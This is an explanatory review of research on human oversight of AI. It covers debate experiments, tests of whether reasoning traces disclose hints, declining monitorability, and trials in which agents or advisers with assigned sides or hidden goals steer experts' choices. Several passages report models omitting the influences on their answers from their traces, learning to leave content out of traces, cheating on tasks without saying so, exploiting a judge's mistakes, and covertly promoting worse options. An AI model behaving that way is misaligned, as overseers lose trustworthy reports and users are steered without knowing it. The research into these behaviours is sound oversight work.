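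This procedure works only if the honest system can find the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the main obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can make an argument that its opponent has no efficient way to refute. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but not which of many plausible steps is wrong. A more recent form of debate avoids this problem, but only for questions that divide into smaller ones in a sufficiently stable way.

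### Debates with and without a source text

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right half the time. The judge can question the AI, but no opponent argues against it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the earlier experiments and find that results depended heavily on whether the debaters had a text the judge could not see.

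In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long passage that they had no time to read in full. In 2023 Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judges could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, including people, when only the debaters could see the text. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used AI models as judges and included tasks in which the debaters had no extra information. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

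A source text gives the judge something to verify. If one debater quotes a sentence out of context, the other can quote the sentence that follows. But hiding the text from judges also makes debate look more useful than it would be to someone who could read it. Judges who know almost nothing about a story learn a lot from a few quotations, whoever chooses them. Comparing debate with consultancy is fairer, because the single adviser in consultancy can quote the text too.

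*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions people already had strong opinions about. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. The AI systems in this study had reference sources to cite, while Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no special source. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants judge statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after people heard from the AI.

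| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims with reference sources: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims with reference sources: single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology without a source text: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology without a source text: single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, the single adviser was persuasive whichever side it took. When it argued for the right answer, 75% of the people who had been wrong switched to it, and when it argued for the wrong answer, 51% of the people who had been right gave up their answer. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with an adviser but only 9% of debates. The sceptics also did better with debate than with an adviser (69% against 64%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

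Debate also made people's confidence more accurate, though not by much in absolute terms. Rahman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing a single adviser.

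In the experiment without a source text, the larger improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, so the debates did affect people's answers. However, the experiment does not establish that people could tell which side was right. The judges in that group started below 50%, so they would have improved even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. Afterwards 53 of 92 were right, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 67%, including 50%. Their nine-point advantage over the group with a single adviser could also be due to chance.

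Combining several judges looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's votes after the debate and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups were right 65% of the time, up from 46% before the debate. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Individual judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of all judgments. An organisation with enough people could accept confident judgments and send the rest to someone else.

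AI judges gained less consistently. When they had no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. An organisation that replaces its human judges with AI models can't assume that debate will help the models.

### One-round debates and AI critics

Palod and colleagues showed people arguments for and against an answer, which resembles a debate with only one round. Years earlier, Bansal and colleagues tried a similar approach, an adaptive explanation that also highlighted evidence for the other answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. They may have become suspicious of the AI without knowing the right answer.

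Debaters try to win and can reply to each other, whereas Palod and colleagues had one model write both arguments. Both differences could matter. One problem in the experiment was a calculus question that the AI had solved correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to divide by two, without identifying any in the solution. In a debate, the debater defending the answer could have pointed to the line where the AI divided by two. The readers in the experiment, who had been chosen because they probably couldn't judge this, had to decide for themselves whether the objection applied.

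An AI critic that only looks for faults in another system's answer has the same limitation. It helps most when it points to something a person can check, such as a wall that a route crosses or a price that the agent misread. If its objections to right and wrong answers are equally plausible, it works like a general warning and makes people reject both. No experiment described here compared a critic, paired arguments and a full debate on the same questions, so it is unclear how much the replies in a debate add.

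It is also unclear how well debate will work as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight methods in four games. For a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the AI became stronger. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which training debaters to win, with a weaker AI as judge, improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

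## Tests of whether stated reasoning shows how an AI reached its answer

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, most people who read a second model's argument thought it helped them understand how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. Such impressions cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers test the model itself. They change something that affects the model's answer and then check whether the reasoning trace mentions what they changed.

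### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the most common version of this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, each with four options. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. The researcher picks a wrong option at random and adds a hint that points to it, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is the answer.
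3. The model answers again. If it switches to the hinted option, the researcher assumes that the hint swayed it.
4. For swayed answers only, a judge, usually another AI model, reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of swayed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint. Suppose a model chooses A on its own and C when given the hint, and its trace gives a chemical argument for C without mentioning the hint. That argument cannot fully explain the switch, because the question was the same when the model chose A.

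Models sometimes switch answers for reasons unrelated to what the hint says. Adding any text to a question can change a model's answer, and a model that switched at random among the other three options could easily pick the hinted one. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter design that uses only questions the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted wrong answer.

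In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the method of adding a hint to a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. By Young's account, they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged worked examples so that the correct option followed a pattern. The hints changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so readers cannot take length as a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

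### Newer disclosure rates

In 2026, Young found higher rates than Anthropic had, with an average of 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to their size. This does not show that traces have become more faithful, because the rate for the same model, DeepSeek-R1, was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, looser judging and updates to the model may explain the difference.

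The scoring method alone can change the result greatly. Young scored the traces in two ways. In the stricter method, an AI judge decided whether the trace's conclusion depended on the hint. In the other, a trace passed if it contained any phrase associated with the hint, and a panel of AI judges decided the remaining cases.

| Hint | Disclosure rate, stricter scoring | Disclosure rate, phrases and panel |
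|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question lists it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the traces in the second row seem to mention the professor, but only about half present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A mention alone would still help a reviewer, who could then ask whether the opinion had mattered. Under the stricter scoring, the models switched to a wrong answer without acknowledging the hint in about one in ten of all runs with these hints.

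A hint in the question is also easier to notice than most real influences. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The information was either in the user's message or in something the model received through a tool, such as the user's emails or browsing history. It either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it. In each condition, about half of the answers followed the preference.

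All 15 models recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in a user message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. A second AI judge found the same main pattern but gave higher rates for every model, so the exact rates depend on the judge here too.

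One of the test scenarios was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Suppose a board member asks an assistant how to vote. The assistant has read the member's email and recommends the vote they already favour, but its reasoning trace covers only housing and costs. The member may take this as a second opinion, even though it partly repeats their own.

### What an omission means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. No short text can list everything that influenced an answer, and a trace may leave out the hint but report the rest accurately. They took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the traces for those answers had helped produce them even though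 they did not mention the hint.

The researchers also had models write many traces for the same question. With the professor hint, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single traces are often incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of its traces would also have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a reviewer usually reads only one. For hints hidden in data or in visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. Incompleteness also cannot explain the cases in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) where models wrote that they saw no hint although their answers followed it.

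A better reason not to dismiss traces is that a model may need them to reach its answer. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, but it can use the words it has already written as notes. It can follow a hint without notes, but it may be unable to solve a problem with many dependent steps unless it writes some of them down. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports research in which answers depended more on the trace when problems required heavier computation, and in models tuned specifically for reasoning. A reviewer who finds a wrong step in such a trace may well have found the cause of the wrong answer. The 25% disclosure rate for hints does not measure how many steps traces omit in hard calculations.

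Even so, an unfaithful trace can be hard to recognise, especially when the answer is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) studied 1,303 traces from four small or older models. People had labelled 45% of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, and 14% of those with right answers. An AI judge then rated how suspicious each trace looked, without seeing the correct answer. Given one faithful and one unfaithful trace, it would rate the unfaithful one as more suspicious about 83% of the time if both answers were right and 68% of the time if both were wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Simpler automatic measures did not clearly beat guessing on wrong answers.

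### Visible reasoning in 2026

How much a model has to write down depends on how much it can do without writing, which has changed quickly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 2, 2026, concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

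According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. If something similar holds outside mathematics, a model may need little of the reasoning it writes for a task as short as reading a loan application.

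In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues report that models that learn to predict text better in the first stage of training can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Later training can give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how useful written reasoning is for monitoring, but they expect it to become less useful as models become more intelligent.

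In March, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over what their reasoning traces contained. AISI later found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over very long traces. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

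Researchers had expected some decline. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that readable reasoning might depend on how developers trained models at the time. For example, training a model to give answers that look good could also change the reasoning that precedes them.

Training might also make traces more useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its own output. The method improved monitoring in three models whose traces had become less useful. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models whose traces had not become less useful. But a trace can be informative in this sense without being faithful. A chemical argument for C is a strong clue that the model will answer C, even if the model chose C because of the professor.

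### What a reviewer can learn from a trace

Many users see a summary instead of the trace, and it can omit the one sentence that mattered. A reviewer who sees only the final answer is likely to miss even more. In Young's tests, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is large enough to matter to people who never see the trace.

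A full trace is most useful for finding errors in what the model wrote, such as a misread price, a faulty sum or an unjustified assumption. It sometimes reveals misconduct too. AISI tested, without planting hints, whether models would cheat on tasks. In some runs, a model discussed in its trace whether a step counted as cheating before taking it, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Often, though, the trace did not mention the cheating. AISI warns that cheating could mislead users who cannot easily verify whether a task has succeeded.

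A trace is much less reliable for finding influences the model did not need to write down, such as the user's opinion. It also cannot show that the model misperceived something at the start, for example by seeing an irregular edge on a mammogram where there is none.

Young's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a hint swayed the answer when the trace does not mention it. The five hints in the table swayed about 34 of every 100 answers. If 70% of the traces for those swayed answers disclose the hint, about 24 mention it and 10 do not. Setting aside the 24 leaves 76 answers, of which the hint swayed about 13%. With a disclosure rate of 25%, the hint would have swayed about 28% of the remaining answers, not much below the original 34%. Both estimates assume that traces mention a hint only when it affected the answer.

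For a single decision, a reviewer who can check the argument may not need to know where it came from. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, a small model answered a mathematics question wrongly on its own. When they added a hint pointing to the correct answer, the model wrote a derivation of that answer with no visible flaw and no mention of the hint. If every step holds up, a reader has good reason to accept the answer, however the model reached it. In cases like this, Fok and Weld were right that faithfulness matters little for a single decision.

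But a reader of the same derivation would probably conclude that the model can solve such problems, when it had just failed this one without help. Models may be especially likely not to mention helpful hints they were given. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's record of correct and well-argued answers may therefore overstate what it can do alone.

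Faithfulness can matter even for a single decision when the argument supports an answer without proving it. Suppose a program recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's large debts, but the applicant's postcode tipped the recommendation. The loan officer can confirm the debts and agree that they are a reason for caution, but they are not conclusive, and the officer may refuse mainly because the program seems to have treated them as too large. The officer would have less reason to defer if the trace had mentioned the postcode. The program might also approve the next applicant with the same debts and a different postcode. To find out, the bank could change only the postcode in a copy of the file and run the program again.

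## Experiments on judgment calls and on calling the AI a colleague

Researchers can also test people by changing one detail, such as which option an AI recommends, and seeing whether their decisions change. This is most useful for decisions with no single correct answer, where the usual way of scoring reliance doesn't work.

### Influence without a right answer

Suppose an analyst has to work out how much a farm advisory service raises productivity. A small farm that produces 10 tonnes gains 8%, and a large one that produces 90 tonnes gains 2%. The average gain is 5% if both farms count equally, and 2.6% if each counts in proportion to its output. The first figure describes the gain for a typical farm and the second describes the gain in the total harvest. A competent analyst could defend either.

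Researchers can measure overreliance only when they know which advice is wrong, as they did in the planted-error studies. If an AI recommends counting farms equally and the analyst agrees, there is no error to detect, and the analyst may have preferred that option anyway.

A coin flip gets around this. For a random half of the analysts, the AI argues for counting farms equally, and for the rest it argues for weighting them by output. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference in their choices must come from the AI:

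effect = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B

Suppose 95% of analysts count farms equally when the AI favours that, and 75% do when it favours weighting. The AI's effect is then 20 percentage points, even though most analysts would have counted farms equally without it. This difference measures how much the AI influenced the analysts' choices, but not whether they would have chosen better alone.

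### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial of this kind. They wanted to test the usual assumption, as described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

The 50 participants practised causal inference, which means working out what a programme caused, often from data in which people chose whether to join. They spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advisory service. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

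Each analyst had to make four analytical choices and a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels directly, adjusting for differences between farms |
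| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

Each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. That was enough to move the estimate past the threshold set by the board.

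A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for the assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. This is an effect of 72 percentage points. If no analyst deliberately went against the agent, the coin flip decided about 72% of these choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option whichever side the agent took, and the agent happened to agree with half of those choices.

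The researchers had registered four estimates:

| What the agent's side might change | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose on the four analytical decisions | +72 | < 0.001 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 | < 0.001 |
| Which policy they recommended | +17 | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

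When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. That was 53 points more often than when it agreed, which implies a rate of about 7% in that case. But the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, so analysts could have taken a side first in at most about 46 of the 200 analytical choices. The agent would have disagreed in roughly half of those, so the 60% is probably based on about two dozen cases. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

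Which side the agent took on the recommendation itself had a weaker and less certain effect. The measured effect was 17 points, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect could be zero or about twice that size. By that stage the analysts had their own estimates, and someone who has just calculated a gain of 6% has little reason to close a service that needed a gain of 4%.

However, the agent had already helped to shape that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent was assigned on four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few recommendations. The assigned sides were predictive because, when a 3% or 4% gain decides the matter, whoever chooses how to calculate the gain has largely chosen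 the recommendation. A cooperative may therefore be keeping less control than it thinks if it lets an agent handle the "technical" choices and reserves the final decision for a person.

### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No one suspected that the agent's side had been assigned. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

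This does not prove that the analysts did not know where their opinions came from, although news reports treated it as proof. Someone asked to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally give reasons for doing so, and a statistician who learned those reasons from a textbook would probably not mention the textbook. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

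Being persuaded by a good argument is also reasonable, but the analysts seldom heard the equally good argument for the other option. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree. A board member reading the report would find sound reasons for each choice, but no sign that a different coin flip would probably have produced sound reasons for the opposite one.

People can also deny an influence when asked about it. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents and undergraduates listing prices that had been manipulated. The prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as the students. The students admitted the influence, but the agents mostly said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment. The language models in the hint tests behaved similarly, since their written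 reasoning often left out the hint that had changed their answer. An organisation that asks its staff how much they relied on AI may therefore learn little about its actual influence on them.

### Fewer flaws, but more uniform choices

凤凰网 reports that 6% of the analyses done with the AI agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without.

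These figures are much weaker evidence than the coin flips. The 11 analysts in the comparison group had chosen not to use AI, so they may have differed from those who did in skill or in how seriously they took the task. The group is also tiny, so if six of its 11 analyses were seriously flawed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. A fair comparison would have assigned analysts at random to work with or without the agent.

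Still, an agent could plausibly both reduce coding mistakes and settle the judgment calls. A reviewer who looked only for mistakes would then rate the AI-assisted analyses highly and miss the agent's influence, because none of the favoured options was a mistake.

That influence matters more if many people use the same model. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose two analysts work separately without AI, and each is equally likely to choose either option on each of the four analytical decisions. They would make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both used an agent with the same preferences and followed it 86% of the time, that would rise to about 33%. Their results would look like independent confirmation, though much of the agreement would come from the agent. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn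 of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

### How far the trial's result carries

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which weakens the guarantee that nobody adjusted the plan to suit the data. Late registration is unlikely to explain the largest effect, because the coin flips were random regardless of when the plan was written, and no reasonable change to the plan would eliminate a 72-point effect. It is a bigger concern for the borderline results.

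Anthropic makes the agent and also studies AI safety, so it could benefit from both favorable and unfavorable findings about the agent. The finding that experts defer to the agent is awkward for a company that sells it for expert work, but it also supports the case for Anthropic's safety research. The low rate of serious flaws is simply good advertising, which is another reason to want that result replicated elsewhere.

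It is less clear how well the result applies to ordinary work. The trial used one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years or less of analysis experience. Someone who had worked for the cooperative for years might have known what the board meant by productivity. The agent was also told to take a side, although it made uniform choices without instructions, which suggests that it often favors one anyway.

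The trial had no group that worked with a human assistant, and a junior colleague who argued well for one option might have had as much influence as the AI. People tend to stay close to the first proposal they hear, whoever makes it. Even so, an AI can advise thousands of analysts at once, unlike a junior colleague.

The researchers suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but the trial tested neither remedy. Asking first may help less than hoped, because analysts often abandoned a side they had already taken.

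Professional experience, education and self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Expertise seemed to matter more in a study described in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), where twenty professionals did a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. The study was small, and participants chose how much to delegate. The two findings are still compatible, because experts can recognize an invalid solution but have no error to find when the agent's choice is defensible.

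Advice can also be deliberately bad. In *PNAS* in September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues reported an experiment in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by about five to eight. In the financial decisions, between 79% and 87% of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. Some of the bad options had flaws that a careful shopper could discover, such as a type of product that did not exist or a purchase that tied the buyer to a subscription. The analysts, however, had nothing similar to look up that would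 have shown them that a coin flip had decided which side the agent argued for.

### Choosing an adviser by its decision or its reasons

When there is no correct answer to check, people can still ask whether they agree with an adviser's decision and with its reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) tested which kind of agreement matters more to them. The study's 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas.

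One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who puts family first, the three advisers would reply roughly as follows:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the person's decision and reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children |
| Shares only the decision | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later |
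| Shares only the reasons | Take the promotion | The extra money is how you will care for your children |

When people chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time. The reported differences imply about 31% for the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision, and 29% for the one that shared only their decision. Many people therefore seem to welcome disagreement, as long as the adviser shares their reasons. This is close to Licklider's hope for a computer that would reveal flaws in a person's thinking.

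The preference weakened when people imagined using the same advisers for new tasks. It shifted by about 13 percentage points towards the adviser that shared both their decision and their reasons, and no adviser was a consistent favourite. People also became more reluctant to use any adviser as the AI's role grew. They chose none 12% of the time when they would only consult the AI, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. This makes sense because people can ignore a recommendation they disagree with but may not be able to undo an agent's action.

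The researchers inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire. Someone who rates family highly may still want the promotion, in which case the adviser counted as disagreeing with them actually agreed. The 40% may therefore overstate how much people want disagreement. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody faced the consequences of following the advice.

The dilemma also shows why finding an AI's reasons agreeable is a poor safeguard. Concern for one's children can support taking the promotion or refusing it. An AI that favours one option can often find an argument for it that appeals to the user's values.

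### Tool, employee or human colleague

Some companies already present AI agents as members of staff. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

The researchers then asked the managers to review and sign off on five documents, either job descriptions or budgets, that contained deliberate errors. They told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool, others that they came from an AI employee, and others that they came from a human employee. The documents were identical, so any systematic difference in reviewing came from the label.

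Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But in organisations that already listed AI agents on their org charts, managers who thought they were reviewing an AI employee's work caught fewer errors than those who thought it came from an AI tool. The difference was about 7 percentage points, or 16%, which implies a fall from roughly 44% to 37%. The first group also held themselves less accountable, by about 9 points, and the AI system more accountable, by about 8, although an AI system cannot answer for a mistake in the way a human partner can. One manager said in an interview that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

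These managers also asked for an additional review more often, in about 72% of cases instead of 50%, which could make up for the errors they missed. If the second reviewer catches 44% of the remaining errors and is equally likely to see a document whether or not errors remain in it, the two reviews together would catch about 56% of errors with the tool label and 57% with the employee label. If the second reviewer also caught only 37% with the employee label, the total for that label would be about 54%. The employee label might therefore do little harm to the final documents but take more of people's time. The extra reviews would help less if the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first.

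The paper is a preliminary draft, and the result comes from about 290 managers split among three labels. The researchers had a reason to expect the effect in this group, since the word "employee" means more where an AI has an official role. The lack of an average effect is also unsurprising. If the label lowered error catching by 7 points among 23% of managers and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by only 1.6 points, which would be hard to detect. But organisations that put AI on their organisation charts tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, so something other than the charts may have made their managers respond to the label.

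In an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, education experts reviewed recommended grades for the same student work. Some believed that the grades came from an algorithm and others that they came from a human grader. Parker (2026) reports in *Humans Monitoring AI* that when a recommended grade was lower than the expert would have given, experts raised it more if they thought it came from AI. Parker also reports a 22% increase in what the article calls an equity gap. This is a relative figure, so it does not show how many marks were at stake.

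The comparison doesn't require knowing the correct grades, for the same reason as the coin flip in the Anthropic trial. If identical work gets different grades under different labels, the label has influenced the result, whichever grade was fairer. But an expert who raises a harsh grade hasn't necessarily checked the work more closely. The expert may examine the student's work more carefully when the recommendation comes from AI, or may feel freer to overrule a machine than a colleague.

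In these two experiments, people corrected the same work less when its source was presented as more of a colleague. In one, reviewers caught fewer errors from an "AI employee" than from an "AI tool", though only where the organisation already used such a title. In the other, reviewers softened harsh grades less when a "human" had recommended them. But in the experiment with physicians described earlier, wrong advice did similar damage whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Wiles and colleagues also found that managers did not oversee AI employees in the same way as human ones. They recommend that companies that give an AI agent a job title also name a person responsible for its work, and set review standards that stop managers from requesting a second review instead of doing the first one properly.

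## Oversight of deployed systems and what people say they do

People who use AI at work face real consequences, and they often know things about a case that an experimenter would have left out. But nobody has marked in advance which of the AI's recommendations are wrong, so researchers who study deployed systems need another way to identify the errors, which an accident occasionally provides.

### Wrong risk scores on a child-welfare hotline

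In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from county records about the family. If a child's score for risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, the program labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wants to skip it needs a supervisor's approval.

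A software fault then gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros for things that the county's records did contain. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls on which workers were free to decide either way.

Workers often made up for scores that were too low. They ordered an investigation for almost 60% of calls that scored between 11 and 15 but should have scored higher, and for about 30% of other calls in that range. Their suspicions were often justified. After visiting, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

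Workers did less well with scores that were too high. When the program wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they still ordered it 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all calls with that label. At lower scores, they investigated about as often when the score was too high as when it was right.

The workers could check the score against the call they had heard and the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to judge calls before the score existed. A worker who ignored the score and read the file would have corrected many of its errors without noticing them, but the workers did not ignore it. Before the program was in use, they investigated 58% of the calls that it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

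This is encouraging evidence about oversight, but it has limits. The recalculated score is the one the model should have produced, which may differ from the child's actual risk. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and nobody knows what happened in families that the county never visited. The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the program was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the program's inputs might have helped the workers find the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

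### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges have much less to check, because they have to predict what a defendant will do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, the judge received an algorithm's risk scores, its recommendation to release or detain, and some details the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. Judges generally made up their minds before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

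The judges overruled the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention. It is hard to tell whether they were right, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence outside. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all, some or none of the detained defendants would have behaved well if released.

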